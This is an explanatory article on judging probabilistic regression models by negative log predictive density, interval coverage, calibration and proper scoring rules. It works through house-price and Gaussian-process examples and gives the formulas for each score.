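# Negative log predictive density and interval coverage as tests of predictive uncertainty in regression

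## What a probabilistic regression model predicts

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as a price, a temperature or a wind speed, from other information. A probabilistic regression model returns a probability distribution over the values the number might take, rather than the single value an ordinary model returns, so each prediction includes an estimate of its uncertainty. Meteorologists, central banks and financial risk managers were already issuing such forecasts when Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed a general way to judge them.

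A predictive distribution can be centred correctly and still be much too narrow or much too wide. Two common checks for this are negative log predictive density (NLPD) and interval coverage. NLPD is the negative log of the density the model assigned to the observed value. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals.

### Why the usual error measure is not enough

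Suppose a model predicts a house's sale price as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 135,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 12,000. A second model predicts a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 3,000. The house sells for 147,000 dollars, 12,000 above both means. Under the first model, this is an error of one standard deviation, and errors at least that large should occur in about one sale in three. Under the second, it is an error of four standard deviations, and errors at least that large should occur in about one sale in 16,000, so this single sale is strong evidence against the second model.

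Root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual measure of accuracy in regression, cannot pick this up. For outcomes $y_i$ and predicted means $m_i$ it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - m_i)^2}.$$

The RMSE formula does not include the stated standard deviation, so the two house models get the same RMSE on any set of sales where their means agree. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) reports a second score next to RMSE for this reason, and *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a small RMSE does not imply a correct spread. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) points out that widely used benchmarks for spreadsheet-like data still rank regression models mainly by RMSE and the related $R^2$, even when the models produce whole distributions.

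The predicted variance, which mean squared error ignores, matters when someone acts on it. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a user who can either issue the model's prediction and incur its squared error as a loss, or abstain and incur a fixed loss. The best policy is to predict whenever the stated variance is no larger than that fixed loss. Mean squared error matches the user's payoff only if the loss from abstaining is infinite, so that the user never abstains. A lender who sends doubtful valuations to a human surveyor does abstain, and if the lender relied on the narrow model, many houses that should go to the surveyor would not.

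### Distribution, density and quantile

The predictive distribution is the probability distribution a model gives for the outcome at one input, here one house. It can be written in several equivalent ways. The cumulative distribution function $F(y)$ gives the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. Quantiles invert this function, so the 90 percent quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90 percent probability of not exceeding. For the wide house model, the 10 percent quantile is about 120,000 dollars and the 90 percent quantile is about 150,000. The range between them is a central interval with 80 percent probability. The house-price example in *Tutorial 1.a* of torchuq, a software library for predictive uncertainty, uses the same dollar figures.

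The density $p(y)$ is the slope of $F$. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A density is probability per unit of the outcome, so it must be multiplied by a width, or integrated over a wider range, to give a probability. With prices in thousands of dollars, the wide model's density peaks at about 0.033, so the probability of a sale within 500 dollars of the mean is roughly 0.033 × 1, or 3.3 percent. With prices in millions of dollars, the standard deviation becomes 0.012 and the peak density becomes 33, but the probability for the same price range is 33 × 0.001, still 3.3 percent. A density above 1 is therefore not a sign of an error. The area under the whole curve must equal 1, so a narrow curve has to be tall.

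TabPFN is a pretrained model for tabular data. According to its developer, Prior Labs, it divides the range of the outcome into buckets, assigns each a probability, and divides that probability by the bucket's width to get the density. For example, a bucket of width 0.1 with probability 0.2 has a density of 2.

Buckets can also represent shapes that a mean and a standard deviation cannot describe. In a toy problem from Prior Labs, the outcomes form two clusters, and the predicted mean falls in the empty gap between them. Landsgesell and colleagues note that a symmetric interval around such a mean would mostly cover values that never occur. In the house example, the mean and standard deviation determine the whole distribution only because the model assumes it is normal.

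### Three intervals under one name

People use "confidence interval" to mean at least three things, and mixing them up can make a sound model fail a test of its uncertainty.

Strictly, a confidence interval is a range for a parameter, a fixed but unknown quantity such as the slope of a line. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard definition, in which a 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true parameter at least 95 percent of the time over repeated datasets. An interval can also describe the underlying function, which is the average outcome at a given input. A prediction interval is a range for the next individual outcome, including noise.

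The same best guess serves for the function and for the next outcome, which is probably why the two are so easy to confuse. In a worked example from Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a straight-line fit gives 150 skin cancer deaths per 10 million people as the estimated average for all places at 40 degrees north, and also as the prediction for one town at that latitude, Chambersburg in Pennsylvania. The intervals differ. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* sets the two formulas side by side. With $n$ data points, $s^2$ the estimated noise variance and $t$ a multiplier that depends on the probability wanted, the interval for the average at input $x_h$ is

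$$\hat{y}_h \pm t\,\sqrt{s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_h-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)},$$

and the interval for a new outcome is

$$\hat{y}_h \pm t\,\sqrt{s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_h-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)}.$$

The only difference is the extra 1. Suppose we knew the average mortality at that latitude exactly, and knew that individual places vary around it with a variance of 400. The interval for the average would shrink to a point, but mortality in a single town would still typically differ from the average by about 20 deaths.

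Lumen Learning's *Confidence Interval and Prediction Interval* gives an example using penguins with 202 mm flippers. The 92 percent interval for their average body mass runs from 4,218 to 4,293 grams, while the 92 percent prediction interval for a single penguin runs from 3,560 to 4,950 grams, which is more than eighteen times as wide. If weights are roughly normal, only about 7 or 8 in 100 new penguins of that size would fall in the interval for the average. Judged by that count, the model would look very overconfident, although its prediction interval might be exactly right. More data would make the apparent failure worse, because the interval for the average would shrink while individual penguins would vary as much as before.

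The penguin mistake is also possible with more elaborate models. A Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution over functions and updates it with data, gives a variance $\sigma_*^2$ for the function's value at a new input. Haußmann and colleagues add the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to get $\sigma_*^2+\sigma^2$ for the outcome, and build their intervals from that sum. Checking observed outcomes against $\sigma_*^2$ alone would leave out the noise.

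NLPD and coverage concern the next noisy outcome, so the interval to check is the prediction interval. An interval's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) found forecasting texts that used "confidence interval" for a range around a future value. He argued for "prediction interval" because a future value is a random variable and a parameter is not. Machine-learning papers still blend the terms; *Probabilistic Pretraining for Neural Regression* (2025), for example, uses "predictive confidence intervals". The kind of uncertainty shown also affects how people interpret results. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. They found that people who saw only the uncertainty of an estimate could substantially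 overestimate treatment effects, and that also showing the variability of individual outcomes made their judgments more accurate.

### Noise and model uncertainty

The spread of a predictive distribution comes from noise and model uncertainty, which the literature often calls aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Noise is the variation in the outcome that remains even for someone who knows the best possible model. For example, two houses with identical entries in the data can sell for different prices. Model uncertainty is doubt about which version of the model is right, because a finite dataset leaves several plausible. More data reduces model uncertainty but not noise.

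For a model with parameters $\theta$ and training data $\mathcal{D}$, Haußmann and colleagues write the total as

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\right),$$

where $\theta$ varies over the versions that the data leave plausible. The left-hand term of the sum is average noise and the right-hand term is disagreement between versions. Suppose three neural networks, trained from different starting points, predict means of 129, 135 and 141 thousand dollars for the house, each with a noise standard deviation of 11. The average noise variance is 121. The variance of the three means is 24. The total is 145, which gives a standard deviation of about 12, the figure of the wide model above. Reporting only the disagreement would give 4.9.

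The predictive distribution should include both parts, since both contribute to the difference between the sale price and the predicted mean. A single sale price shows only the total error. The division between the two parts also depends on the model. If the data omit the state of the kitchen, its effect on price counts as noise, but a model given a column for it can learn some of that effect.

### Calibration and sharpness

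Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 90 percent of outcomes fall below their predicted 90 percent quantiles, and the same holds for other levels. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so it can't be judged from one house sale. The torchuq tutorial gives an example of miscalibration in which about 20 percent of the prices of 101 houses from a Boston dataset fell below the predicted 5 percent quantile.

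Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues note that it depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on the forecasts and observations jointly. They illustrate the difference with an artificial weather problem. Each day's mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome varies around that mean with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and issues a normal distribution around it with variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's conditions and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense given above. The ideal forecaster is sharper, and more useful, because its 90 percent intervals are 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7.

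A 90 percent interval that contains 99.9 percent of outcomes is conservative rather than calibrated. Landsgesell and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call a huge, vague interval "perfectly calibrated" because the outcome nearly always falls inside it. Strictly, that holds only if the interval's label is close to 100 percent.

### Why the checks need held-out data

Calibration and NLPD are worth measuring only on outcomes that were not used to build the model. Chatfield notes that a model's errors on new data typically have a larger variance, sometimes much larger, than its residuals on the data used to fit it. This is because the fitting procedure fits the model to the old outcomes. The analyst may also have picked the wrong model, or the process that generates the data may have changed since. Intervals based on residuals therefore tend to be too narrow.

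In ordinary least-squares regression with $p$ coefficients, $n$ data points and true noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared residual has expected value $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, while the average squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs has expected value $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. With 10 coefficients and 50 points, these are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$. A standard deviation taken straight from the residuals would match the errors on the training data but be about 18 percent too small for new outcomes. Linear regression has a well-known correction for this, but a large neural network that passes through almost every training point has no comparably simple one, and its residuals may provide almost no information about its errors on new cases.

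Prior Labs therefore recommends checking TabPFN's calibration on held-out data before relying on its intervals in production. If someone adjusts the width of a model's intervals to fit a test set, checking the adjusted intervals requires new data.

### A test case with one adjustable number

Real models get several things wrong at once, which makes it hard to see how a check responds to any one of them. A deliberately simple case helps. Let each outcome be

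$$y = \mu(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

so that the errors are standard normal, and let every model know the true mean $\mu(x)$ and predict the distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu(x), k^2)$. The scale factor $k$ is the model's stated standard deviation divided by the true one. At $k=1$ the model is Gneiting and colleagues' ideal forecaster. Below 1 it is overconfident: its intervals are too narrow and catch fewer outcomes than their labels promise, the condition that *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) calls undercoverage. Above 1 it is conservative. Setting the true standard deviation to 1 costs nothing, as it only fixes the unit of measurement. If house prices really do vary around the predicted mean by 12,000 dollars, the narrow house model has $k=0.25$. Checking penguins against the interval for their average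 weight amounts to testing a model with $k$ near 0.05.

Dividing each error by the stated standard deviation gives $z=(y-\mu(x))/k$, which physicists call a pull. Haußmann and colleagues use the fact that pulls have a standard deviation of 1 when a Gaussian model's stated standard deviation is right. In the test case the pulls have a standard deviation of $1/k$, which is 2 for a model that states half the true standard deviation. The RMSE is 1 for every $k$, apart from chance variation in the sample, and any difference between these models' results on a check must come from their stated standard deviations.

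## Defining and computing negative log predictive density

Suppose a model has learned from training data $\mathcal{D}$ and we test it on $n$ new cases with inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$. Its negative log predictive density is

$$\text{NLPD} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\mathcal{D}).$$

Negative log predictive density is the average, over the test cases, of the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the observed value. Lower scores are better. For the house that sold for 147,000 dollars, the wide model has a density of 0.0202 per thousand dollars and a score of 3.90, while the narrow model has a density of 0.0000446 and a score of 10.02.

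The same quantity has several names. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, calls the score of a single outcome the logarithmic or ignorance score. Machine-learning papers usually call the quantity test negative log-likelihood (NLL), though some drop the minus sign and report test log-likelihood, for which higher is better. The average is easier to interpret without the logarithm, because $e^{-\text{NLPD}}$ is the geometric mean of the densities the model assigned to the outcomes. Because the score is logarithmic, no predictive distribution has a better expected score than the true one.

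### The Gaussian formula

For a normal predictive distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the density is

$$\log p(y) = -\log\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Changing the sign and combining the two terms without $y$ gives

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The log-variance term penalizes width by the same amount whatever the outcome. Each doubling of $\sigma$ adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The squared-error term is half the squared error measured in stated standard deviations, so doubling $\sigma$ divides it by four. For the house that sold 12,000 dollars above the predicted mean, the wide model's standard deviation of 12,000 dollars gives a penalty of 3.40 for width and 0.50 for error, a total of 3.90. A standard deviation of 3,000 dollars reduces the width penalty to 2.02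 but raises the error penalty to 8.00. With 24,000 dollars, the penalties are 4.10 for width and 0.125 for error, and their total of 4.22 is slightly worse than the wide model's.

If several models all use the same constant $\sigma$, the log-variance term is identical for all of them, and NLPD ranks them exactly as RMSE does. NLPD adds information beyond RMSE only when $\sigma$ differs between models or between cases.

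This formula is also a common training loss for neural networks. In *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026), each network outputs a mean and a variance for the fruit count, and training minimises the Gaussian NLL. Without the log-variance term, a network could reduce its loss on every error by predicting a larger variance.

The score needs held-out data because a fitted model can score better than the true model on the observations used to fit it. Lindgren gives an example in which a model of the correct form is fitted to 20 simulated observations and compared with the true model. The comparison uses the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which for a normal distribution is twice the log score, minus $\log 2\pi$; lower is better. The fitted model scores 0.943 on the training observations, compared with 1.002 for the true model, but on 2,000 new observations it scores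 1.510, compared with 1.082.

### Five houses scored by hand

Two models predict the same mean price for each of five houses. Model A predicts a standard deviation of 12,000 dollars for every house, and model B predicts 4,000 dollars. Prices and errors in the table are in thousands of dollars, and the last two columns give $-\log p(y)$.

| House | Predicted mean | Sale price | Error | Model A | Model B |
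|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 139 | +4 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 210 | 204 | −6 | 3.53 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 98 | 100 | +2 | 3.42 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 160 | 157 | −3 | 3.44 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 182 | 206 | +24 | 5.40 | 20.31 |
| Mean | | | | 3.85 | 6.31 |

For house 1, model A's negative log predictive density is the sum of a width term, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\cdot 144)=3.40$, and an error term, $16/288=0.06$. Model B's terms are 2.31 and $16/32=0.50$. Model B's score is lower (better) on each of the first four houses, by 0.65 on average. On house 5, its score is 14.9 higher than model A's, because the error is six of model B's standard deviations but only two of model A's. Model B would need about 23 sales like the first four to offset that difference. RMSE is 11.3 for both models.

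Lindgren advises comparing models by the difference in score at each test point, since both scores at a point depend on the same outcome. Here the differences, B minus A, are −0.65, −0.10, −0.99, −0.85 and +14.90. Model A's lead comes entirely from one sale, which the two averages alone don't show.

### Student-t distributions, mixtures and ensembles

Nothing in the definition requires a normal distribution. The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped with heavier tails, which makes large errors less surprising. With location $\mu$, scale $s$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, its score is

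$$-\log p(y) = \log s + \tfrac12\log(\nu\pi) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\nu/2)}{\Gamma((\nu+1)/2)} + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The error now sits inside a logarithm, so the penalty for a very large miss grows far more slowly than the square. A common slip is to enter the standard deviation as $s$. For $\nu>2$ the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-2)}$, so with $\nu=4$ a standard deviation of 4 requires $s=2.83$. If model B kept its means and standard deviations but used this distribution, house 5 would cost 9.38 instead of 20.31, and the average over the five houses would fall from 6.31 to 4.26.

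An ensemble is a set of models, often one neural network trained from several random starting points. If its $M$ members each predict a normal distribution, the predictive density of the whole is the average of their densities, a mixture, with score

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_m,\sigma_m^2)\right).$$

A common shortcut is to replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, as the sweet pepper forecasters do with their four networks. The variance is the average noise plus the disagreement, as before.

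The mixture and the matched Gaussian often give nearly the same NLPD. For the three networks that predicted 129, 135 and 141 thousand dollars, a sale at 147 scores 3.899 under the mixture and 3.904 under the matched Gaussian. But suppose two networks predict 110 and 160, each with a standard deviation of 5. The matched Gaussian has mean 135 and standard deviation 25.5. If the house sells for 160, the mixture scores 3.22 and the Gaussian 4.64. If it sells for 135, in the gap between the two predictions, the mixture scores 15.03 and the Gaussian 4.16. Both calculations are correct, but they use different predictive distributions. A report of an ensemble's NLPD should therefore state which distribution was used, and any intervals checked alongside it should come from the same distribution.

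### Posterior samples

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters $\theta$, called the posterior, instead of a single best setting. Its predictive density averages over that distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ are random draws from the posterior. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) applies this to neural networks that switch off random units at prediction time, with each pass through the network serving as one draw.

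The order of operations matters here. The correct score averages the densities and then takes the logarithm. Code that averages the log densities instead gives an NLPD that is too high, because the logarithm is concave and the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. For draws with a common noise variance $\sigma^2$ and means that have average $m$ and variance $v$, the wrong order gives

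$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-m)^2+v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In this formula, disagreement between the draws adds to the error but does not widen the distribution. If we treat the three networks as three draws, the wrong order gives 4.01 for the sale at 147 instead of the correct 3.90. The gap grows quickly as the draws disagree more. For a calibrated Gaussian model whose draws have a variance four times the noise variance, the gap averages about 3.2, which is more than enough to reverse a comparison.

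Averaging raw densities can fail numerically. If two draws have log densities of −1000 and −1001, a computer working in standard double precision rounds both densities to zero, and the score becomes infinite. The remedy is the log-sum-exp trick. With $a_t$ for the log density under draw $t$ and $a_{\max}$ for the largest of them,

$$\log\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}e^{a_t} = a_{\max}+\log\sum_{t}e^{a_t-a_{\max}}-\log T.$$

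The largest exponential is now 1, and the example comes to −1000.38. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also averages likelihoods over draws, though for a different purpose, and does the whole calculation in logarithms to avoid the same underflow.

Averaging the density over a finite number of draws before taking the log still leaves a small bias. *Sequential Monte Carlo EM for multivariate probit models* (2011) writes a noisy estimate as $p(1+\xi)$, where $\xi$ has mean zero, and expands $\log(1+\xi)\approx\xi-\xi^2/2$. On average, the log is too low by about half the variance of $\xi$, and NLPD is too high by the same amount. A relative error of 20 percent in the averaged density raises NLPD by only about 0.02, and with independent draws the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The approximation assumes small relative errors. An outcome far in the tail, where one or two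 draws supply nearly all of the density, can need many more draws than a typical one.

### Histograms, quantiles and simulated outcomes

With a histogram model such as TabPFN, an outcome in a bucket of probability $q_k$ and width $w_k$ scores $-\log q_k+\log w_k$. The width is easy to forget because $-\log q_k$ is the usual classification loss. For the earlier bucket of width 0.1 and probability 0.2, the correct score is −0.69, and the score without the width is 1.61. If we split the bucket into equal halves, the correct score stays the same, but the score without the width rises to 2.30 although the prediction has not changed. An outcome in a bucket with zero probability scores infinity.

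Prior Labs' *Get Started with Predictive Distribution* shows how to get the bucket borders and logits from TabPFN's full output. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities. The output also contains quantiles, by default nine from 10 to 90 percent. These would be a poor basis for NLPD because one outcome in five would fall outside their range even if the model were calibrated.

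Some models, such as TabICLv2, another pretrained model for tabular data, give only quantiles. Quantiles determine how much probability lies between two values but not how it is spread there, and beyond the outermost quantiles they give only the total probability. The person who writes the evaluation code has to choose the spread, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a model's 90 percent quantile for a house is 150,000 dollars and the house sells for 160,000. With prices in thousands of dollars, spreading the remaining 10 percent evenly up to 170,000 gives a score of 5.30, and spreading it up to 200,000 gives 6.21. Spreading it only up to 155,000 makes the score infinite.

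In *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for tabular regression models, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) deal with this by interpolating the cumulative distribution function, cutting it into equal-width bins and treating the density as constant within each bin. They acknowledge that this is in effect a smoothing scheme. *TabReliBench* (2026) also interpolates a grid of 199 quantiles, from 0.5 to 99.5 percent, but its main distributional score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which it computes from the quantiles without a density.

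Models that simulate outcomes raise a similar difficulty, because a simulated outcome such as a house price is a single number, whereas a posterior draw of the parameters defines a density. *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models* (Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues, 2025) uses models that start from random noise and refine it into a possible outcome over many steps. The paper's version has an explicit Gaussian mixture for the noise at each step, but the final prediction is still a sample.

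NLPD can be computed from a model's samples by placing a small normal curve on each sample and averaging the curves. The score depends on the width of the curves. For five simulated prices of 128, 131, 135, 138 and 143 thousand dollars and an actual sale at 147 thousand, the NLPD is 5.22 if the curves have a standard deviation of 2 thousand dollars and 4.06 if they have a standard deviation of 6 thousand. Comparing a model scored this way with one that has an exact density therefore partly measures the effect of the smoothing.

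### Gaussian processes: adding the noise, and joint densities

NLPD for a Gaussian process requires a predictive variance that includes the noise variance, as its prediction intervals do. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) include it when they score a prediction in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. In GPyTorch, a software library for Gaussian processes, `model(x)` returns the distribution of the function, and `likelihood(model(x))` returns the distribution of the noisy outcome, which is the one NLPD requires.

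GPyTorch's tutorial fits a sine curve from 100 points with a noise variance of 0.04 and tests on 51 new points. NLPD is 0.88 before training and −0.21 afterwards. A model with the exact curve and noise variance would average $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\cdot 0.04)+\tfrac12=-0.19$, so the trained model is about as good as the problem allows, and its slightly lower value is within chance for 51 points. Leaving the noise out of the predictive variance can make a correct model score badly. For example, if the function's variance is 0.002 and the squared errors average 0.042, the sum of function variance and noise, then scoring with 0.042 gives −0.17 and scoring with 0.002 gives 8.31.

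A Gaussian process also predicts how errors at different inputs go together, and this allows a second kind of score. The pointwise NLPD defined at the start scores each outcome under its own distribution. A joint version scores all the outcomes at once. With $\mathbf{m}$ for the vector of predicted means and $\Sigma$ for the full covariance matrix, it is

$$-\frac1n\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \tfrac12\log 2\pi+\frac{1}{2n}\log|\Sigma|+\frac{1}{2n}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}).$$

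According to GPyTorch's reference page, its NLPD function takes a multivariate normal distribution and divides by the size of the test set.

The joint and pointwise scores can differ a great deal. For example, suppose a model predicts the prices of two neighbouring houses with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. If each house sells one unit away from its prediction, the pointwise score is 1.42. The joint score per house is 0.94 if both sell above their predictions, but 3.16 if one sells above and the other below, because the model predicted that the errors would be similar.

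*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) uses two posterior draws and two test points to show that models with the same average likelihood at each point can have different joint likelihoods. If one draw gives the points likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, each point's average is 0.5, the same as if both draws gave both points 0.5. The joint likelihood, averaged over the draws, is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

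In practice, the joint score may add little to the pointwise scores. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020) used it to test predicted correlations and found that the pointwise scores determined it almost entirely, partly because randomly chosen test points usually lie too far apart to be correlated. Pointwise NLPD also pairs well with a coverage check, which compares one interval with one outcome at a time.

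The marginal likelihood is a different quantity, though it looks similar in a training log. It is the joint density of the training outcomes, averaged over the model's prior, and Gaussian process software often trains by maximising it. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) argues against using it to measure predictive quality because it describes only the fit to the available training data. The last training loss in GPyTorch's sine example, −0.07, is a negative log marginal likelihood per training point and shouldn't be read as a test score.

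### Why the number has no absolute meaning

An NLPD of 3.85 can't be judged good or bad by itself, partly because conventions differ. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) defines the general NLPD as a sum over test points and the Gaussian one as a mean. For model A and the five houses, the sum is 19.24 and the mean is 3.85. With base-2 logarithms, the mean is 5.55. Some code drops the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, which lowers every Gaussian score by 0.92.

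Units matter more, because they change the density. If we divide every target by $s$ and rescale the predictions to match, the density at each outcome becomes $s$ times as large, and

$$\text{NLPD}_{\text{scaled}} = \text{NLPD}_{\text{original}}-\log s.$$

Machine-learning code often divides targets by their standard deviation in the training data. If that is 40,000 dollars, model A's predictive standard deviation of 12 becomes 0.3, and its error of 24 on house 5 becomes 0.6. The score for that house is then $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\cdot 0.09)+0.36/0.18=1.71$, which is the original 5.40 minus $\log 40=3.69$. The average falls from 3.85 to 0.16 for model A and from 6.31 to 2.62 for model B. With prices in millions instead of thousands, the averages would be −3.06 and −0.60. A negative NLPD means only that densities above 1 are typical in the chosen units.

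The difference in NLPD between the models is 2.46 in all of these versions, which means that the geometric mean of the predictive density at the observed outcomes is $e^{2.46}\approx 11.7$ times as high under model A. Percentage improvements depend on the units, and a change of units can move either score through zero. If a model predicts the logarithm of price, its density must be divided by each house's price to give a density for price, which adds the average of $\log y_i$ to NLPD.

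For the same reason, scores on different datasets don't show which dataset is easier to predict. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) reports that deep ensembles had test scores of −1.20 on Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, and 3.06 on a concrete dataset. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that a value is meaningful only when compared with others from the same probabilistic setup.

### Standardised log loss

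Rasmussen and Williams supply a reference point. Their standardised log loss subtracts the score of a trivial model, which ignores the inputs and always predicts a Gaussian with the mean $\bar y$ and variance $s_y^2$ of the training targets:

$$\text{MSLL} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\mathcal{D})+\log\mathcal{N}(y_i;\bar y,s_y^2)\right].$$

The mean standardised log loss (MSLL) is the model's mean negative log predictive density minus that of a trivial model. An MSLL of zero means the model is no better than the trivial one, and negative values are better. Changing the units of the target shifts both terms equally, so the MSLL stays the same.

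In the five-house example, suppose the training prices have a mean of 150,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 40,000. The trivial model then has an NLPD of 5.15 on the five houses. Model A's MSLL is $3.85-5.15=-1.30$, and Model B's is $+1.16$. Model B's predicted means are much closer to the prices than the trivial model's, but its one confident mistake makes it worse by this measure than predicting the same broad distribution for every house.

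Rasmussen and Williams use the measure to compare methods that predict the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from positions, velocities and accelerations. On 4,449 test cases, linear regression scores −1.29 and a Gaussian process scores −2.25. Two other methods have no score because they do not produce full predictive distributions.

MSLL removes the units but doesn't make model quality directly comparable across datasets. A low value can reflect an outcome that the inputs determine closely, or training targets so far from normal that the trivial model is a weak baseline. GPyTorch's MSLL function also returns the plain mean log loss if the user supplies no training targets. Its tutorial supplies none, so the −0.49 it prints for the sine example is not standardised. That value is also suspiciously low for a plain log loss, since with a mean squared error of 0.04 and a nearly constant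 predictive variance, the Gaussian formula can't go much below −0.2. Halving the squared-error term once too often would explain the discrepancy, and calculating the loss by hand for a few test points would expose such an error.

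## What the score rewards and how it treats over- and underconfidence

A forecaster who knows the scoring rule can try to exploit it. Suppose an estate agent believes that a house's price follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12,000 dollars. If reporting 8,000 would improve the agent's expected score, the rule rewards a false report, and a model trained to minimise the same score would also learn the wrong standard deviation.

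A proper scoring rule gives no such reward. Let $S(P,y)$ be the penalty for forecast $P$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $S(P,Q)$ be the average penalty when outcomes come from the distribution $Q$. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if $P=Q$ is the only forecast that reaches the minimum. In slides from 2004, Gneiting explains this through incentives: $Q$ is the forecaster's best assessment, $P$ is the forecast actually issued, and a proper rule makes it optimal to issue $Q$.

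R-universe's *Prediction scores* gives two examples of reasonable-looking scores that fail this condition. The first is the squared error plus the predictive variance, which seems to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. In the test case with scale factor $k$, its average is $1+k^2$, so reporting a standard deviation of zero gives the best score. The second is the density at the outcome, without the logarithm, where higher is better. Its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi(1+k^2)}$, which is 0.282 for the honest forecast ($k=1$) and rises towards 0.399 as $k$ shrinks to zero. Both scores therefore reward overconfidence, though taking the logarithm of the second corrects this.

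### Why NLPD is proper

Let $q$ be the true density of the outcome at one input and $p$ the forecast density. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = -\int q(y)\log q(y)\,dy+\int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy.$$

The first integral, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the true distribution, $H(q)$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The entropy doesn't depend on $p$, so only the divergence matters for choosing $p$.

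The divergence is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q\log\frac{p}{q}\,dy\le\int q\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)dy\le 1-1=0,$$

where the integrals run over the values at which $q$ is positive. Equality requires $p=q$ (except possibly on a set of outcomes with probability zero), because $\log t=t-1$ only at $t=1$. NLPD is therefore strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the logarithmic score to Good's work of 1952.

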